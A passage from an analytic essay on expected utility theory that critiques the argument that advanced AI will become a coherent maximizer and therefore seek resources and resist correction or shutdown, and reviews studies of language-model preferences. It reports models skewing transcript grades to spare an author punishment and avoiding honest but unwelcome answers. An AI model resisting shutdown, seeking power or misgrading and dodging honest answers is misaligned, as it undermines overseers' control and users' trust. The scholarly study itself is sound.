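Some of the shrinkage in the gap between buying and selling prices may occur simply because people move toward the last price they saw. Most of these experiments used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid, or the lowest seller sells at the second-lowest asking price. The market price is therefore higher than most bids and lower than most asking prices, so moving toward it leads buyers to offer more and sellers to ask for less. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler found evidence of this in 2001 with ten-person auctions for mugs.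 The gap narrowed when the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, but widened when the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price did.

Loomes and colleagues reduced this bias by using the median price. Their 175 participants, mostly in groups of five or seven, bought and sold the two bets described above in auctions repeated six times. At the end, each person chose directly between the bets.

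| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, 19% chance of 18 pounds | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap, 81% chance of 4 pounds | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| People with reversals, by selling price | 59 | 61 |
| People with reversals, by buying price | 49 | 53 |

The gaps shrank, and they almost disappeared among the traders whose bids set the market price, but preference reversals were as common as before. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had also studied reversals in repeated markets and found somewhat fewer in later rounds. But they used second-price auctions, and their sellers' asking prices followed earlier market prices.

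An auction exposes only some mistakes. Suppose a bet is worth 5 pounds to a woman, but she bids 6. If the price is 5.50, she overpays and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is 4, she gets a bargain and doesn't learn that she bid too much. Someone who misunderstands the auction will miss good trades and may notice, but the auction gives them no sign that their price for the long shot conflicts with what they would choose. Chu and Chu made people aware of this conflict by imposing losses on them.

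### Who ends up with the wealth?

People who never learn might still matter less over time if their money passes to others. Blume and Easley (2006) study this possibility in *The Market Organism*, using a model that builds on their earlier work and Alvaro Sandroni's. Because all the traders in the model maximize expected utility, the results show which expected utility maximizers survive. They can't show that markets eliminate people who violate the axioms.

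Suppose two equally patient traders invest in assets that pay off if it rains or if it stays dry. The chance of rain is 0.6 in every period. One trader knows this, and the other thinks it is 0.5. If their utility is the logarithm of what they consume, each puts a share of their investment into the rain asset equal to their estimated chance of rain. Whenever it rains, the first trader's wealth relative to the second's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Whenever it stays dry, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average logarithmic growth is

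0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020,

or about 2% per period. In the long run, the first trader owns nearly everything, and the market price of the rain asset reflects the true odds. This can take a long time, however. Her relative wealth typically needs about 34 periods to double, and even then there is about a one in four chance that bad luck has left her with a smaller share than she started with.

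More generally, a trader's survival depends on the index

ln β − Σ ρ(s) ln(ρ(s)/ρᵢ(s)),

where β measures the trader's patience, ρ(s) is the true probability of state *s*, and ρᵢ(s) is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero for accurate beliefs and larger for worse ones. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

Patience can therefore make up for false beliefs. Suppose the trader who knows the odds has a β of 0.95, which gives her an index of −0.051. If the trader with false beliefs has a β of 0.98, his index is −0.040, of which −0.020 comes from discounting and −0.020 from his error about the odds. Because his index is higher, he takes over the market, and prices come to reflect his error.

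In this model, the shape of the utility function doesn't affect which traders survive. This result assumes that traders can insure against or bet on every possible state, that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and that everyone becomes extremely averse to consuming less as their consumption approaches zero. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that when people can't trade on every state, utility functions can affect survival and the market need not favor traders with accurate beliefs.

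### Going broke while obeying the axioms

A person can obey the axioms of expected utility theory and still be very likely to go broke. Suppose a man starts with 100 dollars and can repeatedly bet any part of his money at even odds, with a 0.6 chance of winning each time. Each dollar he stakes returns 1.20 dollars on average, so if his utility is proportional to his wealth, he maximizes expected utility by staking everything every time.

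After ten bets, the bettor has a 0.6% chance of owning 102,400 dollars and a 99.4% chance of owning nothing. His expected wealth is 619 dollars, the most any strategy could give him. If he keeps betting as the theory prescribes, he will almost surely be ruined.

A woman who stakes 20% of her money each time multiplies it by 1.2 when she wins and by 0.8 when she loses. These factors are the same as in the rain example, so her money also grows at about 2% per bet. If she wins 60 of 100 bets, her 100 dollars become about 749. Her average wealth after ten bets is only 148 dollars, far less than the man's, but she always has money left to bet.

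She may be an expected utility maximizer too, because staking 20% is the best policy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. But suppose her sister stakes 20% only because their father taught her to, and chooses Gambles 1 and 4 when offered Allais's problems. The sister violates independence and does just as well, because her results from these bets don't depend on whether her other choices are consistent. So obeying the axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for survival.

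A defender of the selection argument could reply that both sisters bet as if they were maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, so selection does produce expected utility maximizers of a kind. They do behave that way in these bets, but we predict this from how money grows when people keep reinvesting it, and the prediction changes with the circumstances. If people could bet at most 1 dollar a day and paid for it out of their wages, a bad run couldn't ruin them. The bold habit would then do better, because staking the whole dollar would gain 20 cents a day on average, while staking a fifth of it would gain 4 cents.

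Selection can therefore support predictions about particular habits in particular environments. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket for 4 dollars that pays 10 if the home team wins, and another for 5 dollars that pays 10 if it doesn't. Anyone can buy both for 9 dollars and collect 10 whatever happens, so the bookmaker has to change his prices or close. We can reasonably expect bookmakers who stay in business to avoid this mistake. But we can't infer that the same bookmaker will choose Gamble 3 over Gamble 4 if he chooses Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, because no customer is waiting to profit from those choices.

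## The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Some AI researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system will eventually behave as if it maximizes expected utility in everything it does, because it will lose its inconsistencies much as a bookmaker with inconsistent prices has to change them or close. They add that such a system would be dangerous, because it would gather resources and resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.

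### The steps of the argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to approximate rational economic behavior. He argued that they will also protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He expected them to adopt utility functions because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. For example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next.

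Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, develops the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, regardless of how much she values oranges relative to apples.

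Yudkowsky argues that if we can't find any consistent set of values behind an agent's choices, the agent must be giving up something it wants and getting nothing in return. He calls this following a "dominated strategy". For choices under uncertainty, he uses a pair of paid swaps much like the trader's offers to the woman who held Gamble 3. He describes his examples as intuitive arguments rather than proofs, and says that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation.

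Bales (2023) set out the argument more carefully in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and concluded that it fails. He calls an agent exploitable if a money pump could leave it with a guaranteed loss. The table adds the usual claim about danger to his version.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| An agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility is exploitable | A theorem, if there is a proof for each axiom and the proof's assumptions fit the agent |
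| Advanced AI will not be exploitable | A prediction about how people and machines will build AI |
| Advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility | A prediction that follows from the two claims above |
| Such agents tend to seek power and resist correction | A prediction about agents with certain kinds of utility function |

None of these claims is a norm. Someone could agree with Allais that a rational person may violate independence and still accept the whole argument, or agree with Savage that a rational person may not and still reject it. People appeal to norms only when they explain why they believe the claims.

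### What the theorems establish

Yudkowsky describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point toward expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and finds that none of them shows that an agent must be representable as an expected utility maximizer to avoid dominated strategies.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What is missing |
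|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey | Expected utility can represent preferences that satisfy certain axioms | Any mention of losses or exploitation |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any restriction on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
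| The complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she may still have no preference even with the extra dollar. Thornley calls this a "preferential gap", and completeness rules it out.

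A trader could try to exploit the gap. The woman starts with the egg and the dollar, and is willing to swap them for the album. She is then willing to swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar poorer. But she can protect herself by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule she keeps the album, which doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred the egg to it.

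Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. An AI system with incomplete preferences could follow the same rule, so we can't infer that a system has complete preferences just because nobody can exploit it. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model behavior, but he doesn't defend this in detail.

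Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Thornley's title is wrong, and proved a small coherence theorem about an agent that puts a price on moving from any situation to any other. If the agent can't lose money on any round trip, it will never pay to go from A to B and from B to C, and then go back to A for free. Thornley answered that this rules out circular preferences but doesn't make the agent an expected utility maximizer.

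Shah and Thornley eventually agreed on the mathematics. An agent with complete and transitive preferences must be representable as an expected utility maximizer to avoid dominated strategies. Shah thought an informal summary could reasonably omit the condition that preferences be complete and transitive. That may be fair to the people Thornley criticizes, but anyone who uses the theorem to predict an AI system's behavior has to find out whether the system meets that condition.

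Bales also finds a gap in the argument for continuity. Suppose an AI system considers some disaster so terrible that it would pay a penny to reduce the risk of it from any level, however small, to zero. This violates continuity, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, because the system gets a reduction in risk for each penny. A fraudster might demand 100 pounds to prevent an infinite disaster, but the system could reasonably conclude that the fraudster is probably lying and that it has better ways to use the money against such disasters. Bales thinks we could still assume continuity to keep the model simple, as long as we remember that it is an assumption.

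Whether an agent must satisfy independence depends on how it treats its own plans. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. An agent can therefore safely violate independence by dropping the second condition, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called "resolute choice". The holder of Gamble 4 chooses this way if she keeps it whatever the trader tells her.

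Even maximizing expected utility doesn't always prevent waste. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post from April 2026, and a related conference paper, *Savage Without Monotonicity*, discuss how this can happen when there are infinitely many possibilities. Savage's axioms allow an event with positive probability to divide into infinitely many cases that each have probability zero. Suppose we improve an act by 1 unit of utility in the first case, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on. The improved act is better in each of these cases but has the same expected utility, so an expected utility maximizer might choose the worse act. Real AI systems distinguish only finitely many cases, so this matters more for the theory than for predictions about AI.

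### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The case for expecting this is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, keep the best systems and discard the rest, and use AI to improve later AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these efforts should tend to remove them.

Bales agrees that this is likely to make systems less exploitable, but doubts that it will remove every inconsistency. Companies also face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

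Greater intelligence may not make an agent more likely to satisfy the axioms. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying them than people do. A more intelligent agent can notice more differences between situations and care about them, which gives it more chances to be inconsistent.

He also thinks the benefits of being unexploitable are smaller than they look. If a system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, it loses nothing unless someone knows about those preferences, wants to exploit them and has some of the mineral to trade. A system that satisfies every axiom is still vulnerable to lies, threats and traders who know more about the market. Developers might therefore protect a system better by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences more consistent.

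Acting exactly as if one maximized expected utility over a detailed description of the world may also require more calculation than any machine can do. A system could approximate this behavior, or achieve it only in the situations it is most likely to meet. Bales thinks a weaker prediction still holds, which is that efforts to make AI competent will push it toward behaving like an expected utility maximizer, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

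Yudkowsky answers the problem of computation differently. He says a powerful AI might go in circles in ways too complicated for people to notice, so it would still look consistent to us. Shah similarly argues that if we could notice a superintelligent system's inconsistencies, so could the system. He adds that the system might leave some uncorrected because fixing them isn't worth the effort, but even then we shouldn't be able to find any we could exploit.

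This makes the prediction easier to defend but less useful. If we can't find any inconsistency in a system's choices so far, many utility functions will fit those choices, and they may lead to different predictions about what it will do next.

### From how AI should choose to how it will choose

Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that a rational agent must satisfy some axiom. Thornley points out that in AI safety they are used to argue that advanced AI *will* satisfy it. Bales warns that these arguments may rely on assumptions that are true of rational agents but false of AI systems. Neither accuses anyone of inferring that AI will satisfy an axiom merely because a rational agent must, but I think the argument makes this mistake easy.

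Yudkowsky ends his essay by recommending expected utility theory as an interim way to check one's own decisions and to predict what a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would look like to us. Alice's trades directly support using it to check decisions, since anyone who sees how she lost three apples has a reason not to trade as she did. They support the prediction about machines only if machines will also avoid such losses. Yudkowsky qualifies this prediction as approximate and as holding "by default and barring special cases".

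Friedman and Savage needed a linking premise, P3, that agents rarely act against principles they believe they would never break on purpose. For AI, even P1, that the agent accepts the independence axiom, can't be assumed. A researcher may find the axiom compelling while the AI system has no view about it. A system might also endorse the axiom whenever asked and still violate it when choosing, as people in the experiments did.

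Readers can overlook the missing premise if they take "intelligent" to mean "good at choosing". A superintelligent system would then, by definition, not pay to go in circles, but we don't know whether the systems that companies build will be intelligent in this sense. Bales instead defines advanced AI by its ability to do scientific, economic, political and other intellectual work at roughly a human level or better. Whether such a system would pay to go in circles is an open question.

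A similar problem arises when goals are part of the definition of AI. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, quotes Omohundro's statement that calling a system an artificial intelligence means "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". An argument that starts from this definition can't show that a capable system must have goals. Shah thinks a system could in principle predict the world very accurately without ever using its predictions to choose what to do. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but points out that this follows from facts about the people who build AI rather than from the nature of intelligence.

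The word "utility" is a third source of confusion. As we saw with redescribed outcomes, any behavior fits some utility function. Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes expected utility if its utility function counts only twitches, but it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense, and this utility function gives us no reason to expect it to seek money or computing power. Knowing that a system's behavior fits a utility function isn't enough to conclude that it has a goal and will protect it. We also need evidence about which utility function it is and how the system works.

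A commenter on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* wrote in August 2026 that arguments about dominated strategies concern whether we can model an agent's behavior in a certain way, not how the agent should make decisions.

Critics of expected utility theory can also confuse norms with predictions. *On The Independence Axiom* concludes that the theory is "bad to describe humans, bad to describe AIs" and bad at describing superintelligences. But it mainly argues that a rational agent may violate the independence axiom, and its evidence about behavior comes from people. Even if that argument is right, developers might still build systems that satisfy the axiom.

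### Replies to Shah

Shah's critics largely accept that a system isn't goal-directed just because its behavior fits some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument "technically sound" but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that consistency doesn't logically require goals.

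Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that systems still face pressure to become goal-directed. This is most plausible for a system that already cares about some outcomes. Suppose a system that manages parcel deliveries buys vans one week to save time and sells them at a loss the next to save money. It could deliver more parcels for the same money if it valued time consistently, so anyone who wants more deliveries has a reason to make it more consistent. The system has the same reason if it cares about deliveries.

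This is a reasonable argument about the direction of change, but it assumes that the system, or someone who can change it, already cares about deliveries. We would also need evidence about real systems to know how strong the pressure is. Shah wrote in reply to Thornley that there are plausible arguments for expecting AI to be goal-directed, but that they don't come from coherence theorems.

Restricting the utility function would also make the argument more informative. Shah expects that a system with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. Bales suggests that researchers could study current training methods to learn which utility functions are likely. They would have to restrict the system's beliefs too, for example by assuming that its probabilities roughly match the evidence. Otherwise they could explain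 any strange action as a sensible response to strange beliefs.

### Premises that could supply the link

Defenders of the argument can base their prediction on an empirical premise about how AI systems develop, rather than inferring it from a norm. There are at least four candidate premises, and each needs its own evidence.

One argument is that training removes behavior that leads to losses. Suppose a company trains an AI purchasing agent in a simulated market with a fee for every exchange. If the agent keeps switching among the same three suppliers, it loses money on fees, and training will probably make this rarer. But the agent may never face a choice like Allais's during training, or may lose nothing by choosing Gambles 1 and 4. In either case, training would not push it to satisfy independence. To test the argument, researchers would have to measure whether systems become more consistent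 as training continues, including in choices unlike those they were trained on.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that training is unlikely to produce a single utility function for all situations. It claims that rewards strengthen values that influence decisions in particular contexts. A system that values both dogs and diamonds could learn not to waste resources that would get it more of either, without trading one for the other at the same rate in every situation. If this is right, we should expect a system to be consistent within familiar tasks but less consistent between them.

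Another possible premise is that developers will build AI to be consistent because customers want reliable systems. To support it, we would need to know what developers are aiming for and whether they achieve it. A hospital may want an AI system to give the same advice when a doctor describes a patient in different words, but the system can do that without ranking every possible state of the world. Shah suggests that developers could also try to avoid the dangers of goal-directed AI by building systems that fit an expected utility model but don't pursue goals.

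Competitors might instead exploit inconsistent systems until their owners fix or replace them. AI could be easier to exploit than people, because an adversary might get hold of a system's source code, as Bales notes. A trader with a copy of the system could try out thousands of offers in private before making a real one. But the owner could respond by telling the system to refuse unusual trades, without making its preferences more consistent. Cubitt and Sugden's result also means that a system immune to money pumps need not satisfy the standard axioms. Evidence for this premise would have to show that exploitation causes actual losses and that owners respond by removing the inconsistencies.

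Omohundro originally proposed that systems will repair themselves. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer, and notes that Omohundro himself admits real agents can only be approximately rational.

Bales argues that an inconsistent system may also have reason not to create a consistent one, using a case like the following. Suppose an AI with the circular preferences about Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose is designing its successor. It could make the successor consistent by having it prefer San Jose to San Francisco, the reverse of its own preference. But the successor might then pay to go from San Francisco to San Jose, which the original AI considers worse.

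Researchers could test the premise by showing systems their own conflicting choices and letting them revise how they will choose in future. They would also need to check whether the revisions lasted and carried over to new problems, and whether the systems also revised their choices to fit a silly rule. People in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiments left many conflicts unresolved, and an AI system might do the same if it saw nothing to gain from resolving them.

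Showing that any of these premises is true would support a prediction only about the choices that the pressure affects. For example, an AI purchasing agent that never wastes money on circular trades might still have no settled preference about whether its owners may switch it off.

### Seeking power without maximizing expected utility

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects AI systems to seek resources because most goals require physical and computational resources, and having more of them usually allows a better outcome. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares find such arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, and try to express them mathematically.

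Omohundro's reason doesn't depend on the axioms. Someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 still prefers more money to less, and an AI system that violates independence could still work out that it needs computing power to finish a task, or that it can't finish if someone switches it off. So a system doesn't have to act like an expected utility maximizer to seek power, and Shah's twitching robot shows that acting like one isn't sufficient either.

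The content of the goal matters more. Bales gives the example of a utility function that adds 1 for every game of chess won, wherever and whenever the game takes place. A system with this goal could always use more computers to win more games. But a system that cares only about making a good legal move in the current game may have no use for a second computer once it has found such a move. Both systems could maximize expected utility perfectly. Bales suggests that studying what goals AI systems are likely to have may be more useful than asking whether they fit the theory exactly, although he would keep expected utility theory as one model among several.

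Many current arguments about AI risk rely on what researchers observe AI models doing, so they don't need expected utility theory. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things. But the reviewer adds that a report by the AI company Anthropic suggests AI models may be starting to want things. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts. When the researchers said that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When they said that a positive grade would lead to punishment instead, the figure fell to 3%.

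This is evidence that the models' answers depended on what they were told would happen to someone else, whether or not their choices satisfy independence. It is weaker evidence that they want anything. They may have learned to avoid punishing others in conversations like this one, without having a goal that they would pursue in other situations or when it conflicted with another task. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test whether the same models protect the author when the task looks different, when nobody mentions punishment directly, and when protecting the author makes them fail at something else.

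## Whether current language models fit the theory

Nobody can yet test predictions about superintelligent AI. But researchers can record thousands of choices made by existing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and check how well expected utility theory describes those choices.

### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Since the answers can vary, the researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and counted how often a model chose each outcome.

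They then assumed that each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x), with random variation of size σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 84% and a gap of 2 into 98%. A computer finds the utilities that best match the recorded choices.

Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over a lamp 84% of the time. If the square root equals 1 for every pair, the parrot's utility is 1 above the kayak's and 2 above the lamp's, so the model should choose the parrot over the lamp 98% of the time. To test this, researchers leave some comparisons out of the fit and check whether the fitted utilities predict them. If the model usually chose the lamp over the parrot, its choices would form a cycle, and no set of utilities could predict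 them all.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes.

A consistent ranking of guaranteed outcomes isn't evidence that a model follows expected utility theory, so "Utility Engineering" also tested preferences over lotteries. It compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the expected utility calculated from the lottery's prizes and their odds. The difference was smaller in more capable models, even when the models had to judge the odds themselves, such as the odds of a future election result.

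This is evidence for the formula, but it doesn't show how often any model violates independence. The fitted scale depends on how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale depends on its choices between lotteries. Because the two scales differ, a model could obey every axiom and still do badly on this test.

### Harder tests of consistency

Averaging over both orders can hide a model's bias toward one label. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. Nine picked one label over the other at least 95% of the time on average. Averaging is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know how a model ranks the options apart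 from this bias, but a user who asks only once gets the biased answer.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. Models then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition, and the best model reached 80.1%. When comparing two versions directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could usually tell which was better.

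The test is strict because one small reversal fails the whole sequence. If reversals were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a reversal at about one step in twelve. Neighboring versions are close in value, while three outcomes picked at random from 500 are often far apart. This helps explain why the same kind of model can produce few cycles and still fail many sequences. But a model also passes if its choices don't change at all as the versions improve. The choices of the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, changed little, which may have helped its score.

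### Which axioms do models satisfy?

Buchanan and Foster's models chose between portfolios described by their average return and their risk. None of the models could reason in text before answering. The table shows their scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choosing one of the listed options | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treating identical portfolios alike | 0.000–0.836 |
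| Monotonicity | Favoring a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoiding cycles | 0.857–1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two options when a worse third one is added | 0.122–0.920 |

These results seem to fit the theory, apart from the second and last rows, but none of the tests concerns the independence axiom. The last test is about the odds of choosing one option over another. If a model chooses A three times as often as B, and adding a worse option C makes A and B equally likely, it scores 0.5. Expected utility theory doesn't restrict these odds, so a low score doesn't necessarily violate it. But a low score is a problem for methods that infer utilities from how often a model chooses each option, because the inferred difference in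 utility between the same two options can then depend on which other options are available.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models satisfy independence, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Models across families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often when they produced reasoning text before answering. Without it, they often failed even basic requirements.

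The two studies also found different attitudes to risk. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were cautious, some much more than others. They estimated each model's caution, β, from the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is a portfolio's average return in percent and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 35%. A model with a β of 0.003, near the bottom of the range they found, values the portfolios at 7.1 and 7.9 and takes the riskier one. A model with a β of 0.011, near the top, values them at 4.8 and −3.1 and takes the safer one.

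When Tak and colleagues let a small model, Qwen3-4B, reason before choosing, it almost always took the option with the higher average payoff. It weighted probabilities almost linearly and showed little loss aversion, so expected utility theory described these choices better than prospect theory. The same model strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. This preference is consistent with Savage's theory if the model assigned the second bet a less than even chance of winning. Researchers would need a pair of choices like Ellsberg's to show a violation.

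These preferences also depend on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act afraid, it almost stopped gambling, yet its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A utility function fitted to a model in one role may therefore predict little about its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other studies in which choices varied with the persona, the order of the options or how researchers asked.

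### Preference or textbook answer?

If a language model always chooses the option with the higher average payoff, its utility might be proportional to the amount of money, or it might be answering the choice as a textbook exercise. Language models are trained on human writing that includes many explanations of how to calculate expected values and why inconsistent choices are irrational.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. They used a version of Cramer's coin game in which the prize starts at 2 dollars and doubles with each further toss, and asked 28 models how much they would pay to play. In one set of trials, 26 models named a finite amount, and the median was 10 dollars, which looks like human caution. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which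 gives it an average payoff of 21 dollars, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that average.

The limit only removes chances of winning more, so nobody who prefers more money to less should pay more for the limited game. But the median bid in the original game was 10 dollars, so at least a dozen models must have offered more for the limited game than for the original. The most likely explanation is that they gave a conventional answer when the average payout was infinite and calculated the average when it was finite. Each answer seems sensible by itself, but the two are inconsistent with that preference.

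If models learn to follow the axioms from text, Friedman and Savage's inference from norms to behavior may work better for AI than it did for people. People who find the axioms appealing write in their favor, and models learn from that writing. But the text also includes Allais's arguments against the axioms and many examples of people being inconsistent, which could weaken this link. Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and most consistent about saving lives and species. They suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote the training text.

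A model that has learned expected utility theory as a textbook rule may apply it only to problems that resemble textbook ones. Researchers could test this by presenting Allais's gambles as an unfamiliar task, such as scheduling repairs, and checking whether the model's choices still satisfy the independence axiom.

### From choices to actions

Asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers shows how it answers such questions. We can use those answers to predict what it will do only if we assume that the same ranking guides its actions. Mazeika and colleagues found some support for this assumption when they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, but this test also measured answers rather than actions.

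Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as government policies and saving the lives of people from different countries. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged pairs of texts without being shown what the sponsor had promised.

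| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome from the model's top third | Outcome from its bottom third | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. A plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to do better and the judges were able to detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model.

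That doesn't quite prove that the utilities are irrelevant to action. An expected utility maximizer works harder for a prize only if it believes the promise and thinks extra effort will improve its chances. The models may have treated the sponsor as fiction, but they didn't simply ignore what the prompt promised, since harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore predict a model's recommendations better than its effort.

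In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and to avoid questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't want to hear. These choices are better evidence of how a model is disposed to act than choices between imaginary outcomes, although they concern only which tasks it takes on.

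### Are more capable models more consistent?

Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles among more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues had. This is what we would expect if training removes inconsistency along with other weaknesses. Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model did best:

| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
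|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made more difference than size here, although it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The disagreement about capability may come from the tests, since a model can get better at ranking very different outcomes without getting better at ranking similar ones. Stronger models have since replaced all of the models tested.

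Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied another kind of consistency by giving models the same tasks many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

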